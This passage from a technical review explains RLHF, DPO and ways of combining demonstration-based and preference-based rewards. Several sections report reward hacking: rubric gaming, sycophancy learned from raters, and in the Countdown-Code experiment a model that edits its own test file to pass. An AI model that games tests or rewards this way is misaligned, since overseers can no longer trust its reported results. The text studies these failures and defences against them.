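RLHF next trains the policy to maximize the learned reward minus the KL penalty. The formula for the best policy, given earlier without proof, takes a few lines to derive. For one question, write π(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's. The objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

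−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide each term by Z to get a proper distribution, π*. The objective becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The policy has no influence on Z, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

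π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

If the reference policy gives only replies A and B, equally often, the best policy at β = 1 gives A 80% of the time, the same as the share of doctors who prefer it. At β = 0.5 it gives A 94% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the odds in favour of A are about a million to one. When a clear majority prefers one reply, a small β makes the policy give that reply almost every time, so its replies are less varied.

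Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible text, so RLHF approaches π* by trial and error. The early language-model work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward, so that an answer counts as good only if its reward is higher than predicted. Zeng and colleagues describe two later algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, that save the memory this network uses by instead sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each one's reward with the group's average.

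### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim for the same policy with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO follows from the formula for π* in three steps:

1. Solve the formula for the reward: r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.
2. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers respond to the same question, so β · ln Z appears in both rewards and cancels. The probability that people prefer A to B now depends only on π* and π_ref.
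3. Replace π* with the model in training, and adjust that model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is

−ln σ( β · ln( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

The cancellation in the second step removes the only quantity that was impractical to compute, leaving ordinary supervised training on pairs of answers. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

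GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. The largest models tested had about six billion parameters.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different text. DPO trains only on the answers in its data set, while RLHF uses the reward model to score new answers that the policy writes during training. DPO's implicit score also tends to rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does, and researchers disagree about why.

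### The founding experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. Their best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. Few people could steer its joints through the movement or write a reward for it, but almost anyone can see which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, so the backflip shows only that the method can work.

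They also tested the method more systematically, on tasks with a known reward that they hid from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. On some games the method did as well as training on the real score, but it never learned to finish the first level of Qbert, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds from that game are hard to judge. Raters were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them numerical scores, which is the main reason the researchers chose comparisons.

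In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to this method. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that they pretrained the agent on the demonstrations and also used them as comparison data, assuming that a human always plays better than the agent. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaced the human rater with a model that interprets images and text, and had it rank clips of a simulated robot arm in groups as well as in pairs.

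*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was the first clear success of preference learning for text. The team fine-tuned models on about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. They then collected nearly 65,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and optimized it with PPO. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only on the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences, it was about 65% after a correction for the model's longer summaries.

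However, the summaries that people quickly write at the end of Reddit posts are easy to beat. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a fair test would have spent the same amount of labelling time on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. Their experiment shows that optimizing preferences beats imitating the Reddit summaries, but not that a comparison is worth more than a carefully written example.

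OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained a model called InstructGPT in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one reading of the answers produces a lot of data. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs.
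3. They optimized the policy on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no labels, using PPO with a KL penalty.

Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This often-quoted result measures the benefit of all three training stages together, because GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor preferences. A better test of preferences compares the full-sized InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only the first stage, training on demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. This comparison also favours preferences somewhat, because InstructGPT was trained on more human data.

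### AI feedback and written rubrics

Language models now do much of the judging. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers were already using models to label pairs of answers in 2022, with people supplying only written criteria. *S2J* (2025) describes a newer kind of reward model, the generative reward model, which reasons in words about two answers before naming the better one. It is trained with a reward of 1 when its choice matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise.

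Another extension replaces the single overall judgement with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gave the approach its name. A judge model checks an answer against the criteria, and the points it earns become the reward. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria, is a common source of rubrics for medical questions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on 4,000 of these conversations and kept the rest for testing.

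*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how HealthBench computes its scores. Each criterion carries positive points for good content or negative points for bad content, and the score is the sum of the points an answer triggers divided by the total positive points in the rubric. A rubric for the headache question might give 6 points for asking about sudden onset and 4 for suggesting rest and a painkiller, and subtract 8 for telling the patient to stop a prescribed drug. A reply that did all three would score (6 + 4 − 8) / 10, or 0.2. Unlike a bare comparison, a rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit, but a policy can learn to game a fixed list of criteria.

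Preference comparisons are still used alongside rubrics. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics for emotional-support conversations, and it earns reward when its rubric gives the higher score to the response people preferred. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to pairwise judgements of coding agents' work. These scores distinguish between attempts that got the same result on a pass/fail test. According to *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, remain pervasive in language model training.

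### Judging is often easier than doing

The main argument for preference learning is that recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one. Some problems in computer science have this property. Given a map of towns and roads, checking that a proposed round trip visits every town exactly once takes one pass through the list of towns, while finding such a trip may take an enormous search. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models, with the policy as the generator of answers and the reward model as the verifier. If the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for writing one, a limited number of human judgements may be enough to learn the first rule but not the second. Reinforcement learning can then search for answers that satisfy the first rule, which takes computing time but no more human labels. This would explain why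 RLHF can outperform DPO when both use the same comparisons.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a DPO model doesn't have to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. In an experiment on the round-trip problem, DPO-style models learned to identify valid routes without being able to produce any. Judging answers was easier than writing them in this case, but that difference doesn't explain why DPO models rank answers less accurately.

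There is also evidence from open-ended writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote multiple answers and selected the one they preferred. With only two candidates, the chosen answer won more than half of its comparisons. The win rate rose with the number of candidates and was higher for the larger model. These models could apparently recognise better writing than they usually produced.

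Medical advice is a harder case because a reader needs nearly as much knowledge as the writer to tell whether a reply about chest pain overlooked a serious cause. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that judges that are accurate, hard to fool and need few resources exist only in formal settings, such as proof checking, running programs and games, and that a model can't improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good from bad. In its simulation, though, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality still produced half the improvement of a perfect judge when picking the best of many candidates. But the simulation held that correlation fixed, and a policy under heavy optimization tends to find the answers on which the judge is wrong.

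### Which differences matter

Demonstrations show what people do but not which parts of it are important. Stiennon and colleagues observe that supervised training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the example. A rater who sees both will object to the invented fact and probably not notice the synonym. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half its answers.

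Stiennon and colleagues found bad demonstrations in a standard collection of news articles and summaries. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the summaries an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the articles 6.23. Length explained some of the difference, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after the researchers corrected for it. The summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 20 cases the researchers examined where labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the highlights omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Labellers would therefore rate a model that matched these demonstrations perfectly below one that copied the first three sentences of each article.

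In the headache example, doctors tell 1% of patients to stop a prescribed drug. A discriminator would not push the policy below that share, but optimizing a preference score could. Suppose reviewers choose either of the other replies over this dangerous one 95% of the time, which makes the reward gap ln 19, or 2.94. If the reference policy reproduces the doctors' percentages and β is 0.5, the best policy gives the dangerous advice about once in 36,000 replies. Stiennon and colleagues similarly argue that imitating human drivers may be substantially less safe than optimizing for the driving people prefer.

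### Surpassing the demonstrators

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested whether rankings let a learner outperform its examples. Their method, T-REX, starts with mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that better demonstrations get a higher total reward than worse ones, and then trains a policy to maximize that reward with reinforcement learning. If the learner can infer from the ranking what makes a good demonstration better than a poor one, the policy can make further improvements of the same kind and outperform the best demonstration.

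For each of eight Atari games, the researchers trained T-REX on 12 recordings from versions of a program at various stages of learning to play, with the on-screen score hidden. They trained GAIL on ten recordings from the best of those versions.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
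| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. This is good evidence that a learner can surpass its demonstrators, but much weaker evidence against discriminators, because earlier work had found that adversarial methods fail on Atari even with near-perfect demonstrations. Simulated running robots allow a fairer comparison, because GAIL is known to work on them. In these tests, T-REX outperformed both GAIL and a form of behavioural cloning in six of eight settings.

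The rankings in the Atari experiment came from the true game scores, which a developer who needs to learn a reward wouldn't have. So Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers, who ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test with recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human recording in three of five games.

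T-REX did better than its demonstrations in seven of eight games, but some of the individual results are less reassuring. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Qbert, it tracked the true score poorly, and the policy got its huge total by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the demonstrations. In Hero, the policy scored zero after learning from demonstrations that averaged 6,742, while behavioural cloning scored 2,167. A policy that extrapolates from a ranking isn't held to the level of the demonstrations, so it can do much worse than them as well as better.

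### What the method assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one scale of value for the answers to a question, but real groups may have no such scale. If a third of patients rank replies in the order brief, detailed, sympathetic, another third in the order detailed, sympathetic, brief, and the rest in the order sympathetic, brief, detailed, then two-thirds prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to sympathetic, and two-thirds prefer sympathetic to brief. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, which wrongly predicts an even split for each pair. Lasting disagreement is probably a more common problem. If 60% of patients always want brevity and 40% always want detail, a policy with β = 0.1 that initially gave both equally often will end up giving the brief reply 98% of the time.

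Supporters reply that raters agree enough for a shared scale to be a useful approximation. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were in the training data. But one company had selected these contractors for one job, and Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligns a model with that group, not with human values in general. Rafailov and colleagues mention work that gives up the shared scale and looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the three-way example, such a policy would give each kind of reply a third of the time.

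Raters also have to be able to see what matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if raters prefer replies that agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the reward model can learn to score those replies highly. The usual remedy is to improve the judging. After labellers in an earlier summarization project approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On a test set, these labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. For medical advice, a developer can hire physicians. For work that even experts struggle to check, Stiennon and colleagues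 propose training AI systems to help the raters. The assumption that raters can see what matters is still the hardest to defend, because high agreement doesn't rule out errors that everyone overlooks.

Finally, the comparisons must cover the kinds of output that the policy will later produce. A reward model trained only on ordinary medical replies may give a strange one an arbitrary score, and reinforcement learning will find the strange replies that score well. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy close to the text that people compared. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues did so throughout training, and got worse results when they gathered every comparison at the start. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models partly on more than 8,000 comparisons between outputs of policies already trained with reinforcement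 learning. New comparisons let a developer refit the reward to the policy's latest behaviour, much as GAIL refits its discriminator, except that people have to supply the new labels.

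## The case that the two are one method and work best together

A developer who has only demonstrations can still train a preference model by pairing each demonstration with the policy's answer to the same question and always marking the demonstration as preferred. A preference model trained on these pairs learns the same reward as a discriminator. People who hold the third position conclude that demonstrations and comparisons are two kinds of evidence about one reward, and that a developer should use both.

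### Why both kinds of training give the same reward

Suppose A and B are two replies to the headache question, and one of them came from a doctor and the other from the policy. The doctor wrote A and the policy wrote B with probability p_demo(A) · p_policy(B). The reverse happened with probability p_demo(B) · p_policy(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that A is the demonstration, and so the recorded winner. In the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so

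r(A) − r(B) = ln( p_demo(A) / p_policy(A) ) − ln( p_demo(B) / p_policy(B) ).

A discriminator is a preference model whose label is always "the demonstration wins". If a preference model is trained on such labels, with each pair containing one demonstration and one reply from the model being trained, the best reward difference between any two replies equals the difference in their log density ratios (demonstrations over model replies). Each reply's reward must then equal its log density ratio plus a constant. The best discriminator's log-odds are the same log density ratio.

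For example, let A be a reply that asks about other symptoms and B a reply that just recommends a painkiller. Doctors give A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the policy does the opposite. If we pair random replies from each, 64% of pairs have a doctor's A and the policy's B, and 4% have a doctor's B and the policy's A. In the other 32%, the two replies are the same and don't affect the reward gap. A is preferred to B by 16 to 1 in the mixed pairs, so the preference-based reward gap is ln 16, or 2.77. The best discriminator gives A log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39, and B −1.39, so the gap between them is also 2.77.

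A's record of 16 wins to 1 partly reflects how seldom the policy gives that reply. It does not mean that sixteen doctors in seventeen think A is better. If the policy gave A 80% of the time, as the doctors do, A would win only half the mixed pairs and the gap would be zero. If a rater labelled the pairs by quality instead, the gap would not depend on how often the policy gave each reply.

Zeng and colleagues reach a similar equivalence through the theory of choice. A comparison records which of two answers a person picked, and one can treat a demonstration as a record of which answer a person picked out of all possible answers. When only two answers exist and the reference policy gives them equally often, the models of comparisons and demonstrations are identical. Zeng and colleagues also point out that this reading has a weakness because it assumes the person was aware of every possible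 answer. A doctor who recommends a painkiller without asking whether the pain came on suddenly may not have thought to ask, in which case the demonstration is poor evidence that the doctor prefers not to ask.

### What the KL penalty does with a discriminator's reward

Now put this reward into the RLHF objective. Train the discriminator to tell demonstrations from the reference policy's answers, use its log-odds as the reward, and set the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 1. The policy then maximizes

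Σ π(y) · [ ln( p_demo(y) / π_ref(y) ) − ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = Σ π(y) · ln( p_demo(y) / π(y) ) = −KL(π‖p_demo).

The reference policy cancels, leaving the negative of the reverse KL divergence between the policy and the demonstrators. This reaches its maximum of zero when the policy matches the demonstrators exactly, so RLHF with this reward and this β is imitation learning.

With any other β, the formula for the best policy gives

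π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( p_demo(y) / π_ref(y) )^(1/β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". In the example, the reference policy starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of A, and training multiplies those odds by 16 to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of replies that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
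| 0.1 | about 275 billion to 1 | almost 100% |

At β = 2 the policy moves only part of the way towards the doctors' behaviour, and at β below 1 it moves past it. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on a reward learned entirely from demonstrations almost never gives a reply that doctors give one time in five. A discriminator's reward therefore protects against exaggeration only if the developer sets β to 1 or refits the discriminator as the policy changes.

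Conversely, RLHF already matches a target distribution, built from the reference policy and the preference score r. Up to a constant, r/β is the log density ratio between that target and the reference policy, so a discriminator would learn the same reward from demonstrators who answered according to the target.

If the mathematics is the same, the two routes can differ only in where the label comes from, how strongly the policy optimizes the reward, and whether the reward changes during training. The source of the label probably matters most when the policy's answer is better than the demonstration, because a rater can mark the policy's answer as the winner, while a discriminator is always trained with the demonstration labeled as the winner.

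### SPIN: a language model as its own discriminator

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) turned this equivalence into a training method for language models, called SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round, the model answers questions from a set of demonstrations. A new copy of the model then trains on what amounts to the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and the old copy's answer as the rejected one. The old copy also serves as the reference policy. The new copy writes the rejected answers for the next round. SPIN has no separate discriminator, because the ratio between the two copies' probabilities acts as the reward, as it does in DPO.

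Chen and colleagues proved that a round trained to its exact optimum follows the formula above, with the old copy in place of the reference policy. They conclude that the process converges on the demonstrators' distribution, and recommend a larger β as the model gets close. But under the formula, the process converges only if β is above 0.5, because each exact round multiplies the remaining gap in log-odds between model and demonstrators by 1 − 1/β. At β = 1 the gap closes in one round, and at β = 2 it halves every round. At β = 0.5 the factor is −1, so in the headache example the share of A would swing between 20% and 98.5% forever. With a smaller β, each swing would be wider than the last. Real training rounds stop well before the exact optimum, which makes them more stable.

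The experiments started from a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 of the prompts from those dialogues. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with a smaller gain each round. Further SFT on the same dialogues added less than a point. After two rounds, the SPIN model scored higher than a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. OpenAI's models had produced the dialogues, although Chen and colleagues describe the data as human-annotated. SPIN was therefore imitating stronger models, and neither method in the comparison relied on human judgement.

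Zeng and colleagues later ran SPIN on a similar model. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored out of ten, rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round, then collapsed to 3.29 after the second. They also tested the version with separate parts, in which a reward model is trained to prefer demonstrations to the policy's latest answers and the policy is then trained against that reward model with reinforcement learning. That version scored 6.33 after the first round and 6.60 after the second. Overshooting could produce a collapse like SPIN's, but a single run can't establish the cause. In Chen and colleagues' own tests of SPIN, the MT-Bench score improved from 5.94 to 6.78.

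### One reward from demonstrations and comparisons

If both kinds of data inform the same reward, a developer can fit one reward model to both. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called AIHF. Each update to the reward model raises the reward of demonstrations, lowers that of the policy's current answers, and widens the gap between the answers raters chose and those they rejected. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats. With no weight on the demonstrations, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF.

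Li and colleagues use a small example to explain why the joint method should work better than the usual SFT followed by RLHF. Two answers are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split 50 to 50, and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4 in favour of the first answer. SFT correctly learns to give each answer half the time. RLHF at β = 1 then applies a reward gap of ln(6/4) and gives the first answer 60% of the time, so ten noisy comparisons have overridden a hundred demonstrations. The joint method pools the counts, which favour the first answer 56 times in 110, and gives that answer 51% of the time. If the numbers are reversed, with ten demonstrations splitting 6 to 4 and a hundred comparisons splitting evenly, RLHF again ends at 60% and the joint method at 51%. RLHF gives the same result in both cases because it multiplies the two estimates without accounting for how much data each is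 based on.

Pooling is justified only if demonstrators and raters share the same reward, and if demonstrators choose among answers as randomly as the formula for the best policy assumes. If doctors write one kind of reply but prefer to read another, the pooled estimate falls between the two and may describe neither. Pooling also discards the disagreement, which could be informative, for instance as a sign that the doctors wrote in a hurry.

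The joint method did better in the original experiments, but their design favoured it. On three simulated robots, Li and colleagues combined high-quality demonstrations with comparisons between low- and medium-quality runs, and AIHF did much better than RLHF. A method that uses good demonstrations to correct a reward learned from mediocre comparisons is likely to do well in that setup. They also trained language models with up to a billion parameters to be helpful, using 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons. AIHF scored higher than RLHF and stayed closer to its starting point in KL divergence. But the reward model that graded the results had also selected the demonstrations, which gave an advantage to the method that relied more on them.

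Zeng and colleagues report a more modest benefit with a 7-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, a reward fitted to both kinds of data was right 72.6% of the time, against 71.2% for one fitted to comparisons alone. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. On difficult chat questions, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

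### VARL: multiplying a verifier by a discriminator

The most informative experiments on combining rewards keep the two signals separate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, start from the complaint that a verifier ignores everything about an answer except whether it is correct. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

verifier's mark × discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration.

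If a repaired program passes its tests and the discriminator gives it a 70% chance of being a person's work, its reward is 0.7. A complete rewrite that also passes but gets only a 10% chance receives 0.1. A program that fails its tests receives nothing, however human it looks.

The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the discriminator's average score on those answers. VARL uses a probability for this score, instead of the log-odds in the formal argument, because a negative average score would lower the average reward as the pass rate rose. The ideal discriminator's log-odds average below zero on the policy's own output until that output matches the demonstrations perfectly. The probability lies between 0 and 1, and it tends to 0.5 as the policy's passing answers more closely resemble the demonstrations. At 0.5, every correct answer earns the same reward, so only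 correctness affects it.

The policy and the discriminator start as copies of one model, and both keep training. Three precautions keep the training stable. The discriminator receives only the policy's passing answers, since its score does not affect the others. Half of those answers are recent and half come from a replay buffer, as in RARO. The discriminator's training pauses whenever it classifies more than about 80% of the newest batch correctly, so that it does not get too far ahead of the policy.

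For bug fixing, the demonstrations were 22,000 repairs that people had made to their own competition programs, and the verifier was a set of tests. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone did. The model trained on tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, whereas VARL's repairs changed about as many tokens as people's did. SFT and training only on the discriminator's score also led to small edits, but neither made the model much better at fixing bugs. RARO's reasoning critic did teach correctness without a verifier, though on different tasks.

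For stories, the "verifier" was a preference judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared the policy's story with a person's story for the same prompt and picked the better one. The demonstrations were 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit writing forum. This is the closest there is to a direct test of the two rewards, because the judge compares a demonstration with the policy's output, the same kind of pair that appears in the equivalence. The judge's label records which story is better, while the discriminator's label records which one a person wrote.

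When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the judge alone, more than half of its stories were ominous, compared with about 10% of the human ones, and 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent under every other method. With the discriminator alone, its stories stayed close to the human mix, but their win rate against human stories rose only slightly. VARL, which combines the two, raised that rate from 2% to 22%, as measured by GPT-5.5, a stronger judge not used in training. Training on the judge alone gave a marginally higher win rate, but VARL's stories were much more varied and more like people's. They were still not as good as the human stories, since equal quality would have meant a 50% win rate.

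In Countdown-Code, the model writes a program that combines given numbers to reach a target, and returns it with a test file that it is not supposed to change. The verifier runs the program against the returned test file, so the model can pass by editing the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated in this way. A second check, which did not contribute to the policy's reward, used the original test file to measure true accuracy.

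Training on the flawed verifier alone led almost entirely to cheating. Adding a KL penalty left the cheating rate above 96% at every strength Damani and colleagues tried. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a verifier that could not be fooled. Cheating began to spread around the thirtieth training step but then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to classify such outputs as the policy's.

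The density ratio supports that explanation. If 90% of the policy's passing answers cheated, against 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator would give a cheating answer a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, chance of being a demonstration, and an honest answer a 90% chance. But by the same arithmetic, the cheating rate should settle at 10% or higher, because a policy that cheats less often than the demonstrators gets more reward for cheating than for answering honestly. The actual rate was lower than faithful imitation would have produced, possibly because a policy that has almost stopped cheating rarely produces a cheating answer for training to reinforce.

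Damani and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's failure to its working token by token, which lets an answer cheat while reusing most of the reference policy's ordinary wording. The penalties were also very weak. If the reference policy cheated in one answer out of a hundred, a policy that always cheated could have a divergence from it of only ln 100, or about 4.6. At the largest weight tested, 0.01, that divergence lowers the reward by less than 0.05 points, while cheating raises it by most of a point. The experiment shows that penalties of the size people commonly use don't stop this kind of cheating. Damani and colleagues did not test a weight near 1, which the equivalence requires and which would presumably also have left the model little room to improve at arithmetic.

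### Adding the rewards, and choosing what to match

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. This made little difference for bug fixing but worked much worse in Countdown-Code. Under addition, a cheating answer that the discriminator detects still gets the verifier's full point, while an honest attempt that fails gets at most the discriminator's score. Under multiplication, the detected cheat gets close to nothing. AIHF combines its two sources by adding losses, which is a different operation, but a developer who adds a preference score to a discriminator's score would face the same problem.

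The discriminator's input also mattered. In the story task, it normally received a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by Gemini. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short as each model adjusted to the other, and the judge's reward ended up lower. In the other two tasks, the discriminator received only the finished code, without the reasoning that preceded it.

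A description or an extract limits the discriminator to certain features, so the developer decides which properties of the demonstrations count. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator once to separate real images from a generator's, using features from a pretrained network. They then optimize the generator using the discriminator's log-odds as the reward, with a KL weight of 1. In the ideal case, this makes the smallest change to the generator, in KL divergence, that matches the distribution of those features to that of real images, and it leaves anything the features don't capture unchanged.

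For a medical chatbot, a discriminator shown only the diagnosis and recommended treatment would not affect the tone of the replies, and one shown only the tone would do nothing about dangerous advice. Raters implicitly decide which features matter when they object to an invented fact but overlook a synonym. A developer who relies on demonstrations has to decide this in advance, and may not yet know the answer.

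### A discriminator in place of the KL penalty

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, combine the two ideas differently. Their method, GANPO, keeps the usual preference loss, such as DPO's, and adds discriminators that try to tell the policy's internal representation of an answer from the reference policy's. GANPO penalizes the policy when they succeed. The "real" examples are the reference policy's representations rather than demonstrations, and the discriminators act more like the KL penalty. The method compares representations because distance measured in tokens is a poor guide to meaning. "Hi there" is almost the same string as "Hit there" but is closer in meaning to "Good morning to you", with which it shares no words.

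The improvements in ordinary use were small. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to 805 instructions, GANPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, and from 32.3% to 33.9% for one with 8 billion. Each gain is about the size of the sampling error, although results with a second preference method, SimPO, also improved. The benefit was clearer when Jiang and colleagues made the models choose their words more randomly. DPO models then got worse at following formatting instructions faster than GANPO models did.

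They also checked how well different scores ranked very random text, using a stronger reward model as the standard. An ordinary reward model trained on comparisons had a correlation of 0.14 with the standard at one level of randomness and −0.50 at a higher one, so at the higher level it tended to give higher scores to answers the standard rated worse. The discriminator's correlations were 0.59 and 0.52. This is evidence that a discriminator can remain informative on text unlike anything raters compared, though the standard was another learned model rather than human judgment.

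Jiang and colleagues considered using a stronger model's representations as the real examples, but they argue that the discriminator would then pick up superficial differences in style and stop being useful. They use the reference policy's representations instead, so GANPO inherits that policy's flaws. It also has more settings to tune than DPO. Its results support using discriminators to stabilize preference training, but they provide little evidence about the value of demonstrations.

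### Whether the faults combine too

Multiplying the rewards seems to make exploitation harder, even though a combined method could plausibly inherit all the faults of its parts. An answer has to satisfy the verifier and also resemble a demonstration, so a trick that works on only one of them earns little reward. This happened in Countdown-Code, where nine demonstrations in ten were honest. The protection disappears if both sources share a fault. For example, if patients like being given antibiotics and doctors prescribe them too often, the preference score favours antibiotics, and the discriminator penalises the policy only when it prescribes them more often than the doctors do.

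The quality of the demonstrations still limits the result, but only partly. VARL's discriminator was given the form of a program but not the reasoning behind it, and accuracy improved about as much as with the verifier alone. But a thorough rewrite would still have earned a low reward, even if it was better than any small repair, because people rarely make one. A developer who trains a model to match some feature of the demonstrations gives up the chance to improve on that feature.

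The instability of discriminator-based training carries over in full to the combined method. Damani and colleagues say that they reduced it through engineering but did not eliminate it, and the swings in story length show what can happen when a discriminator relies on the wrong feature. Their method also needs a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations, and they leave noisier verifiers and scarcer demonstrations to future work. They don't claim that the method will always prevent reward hacking.

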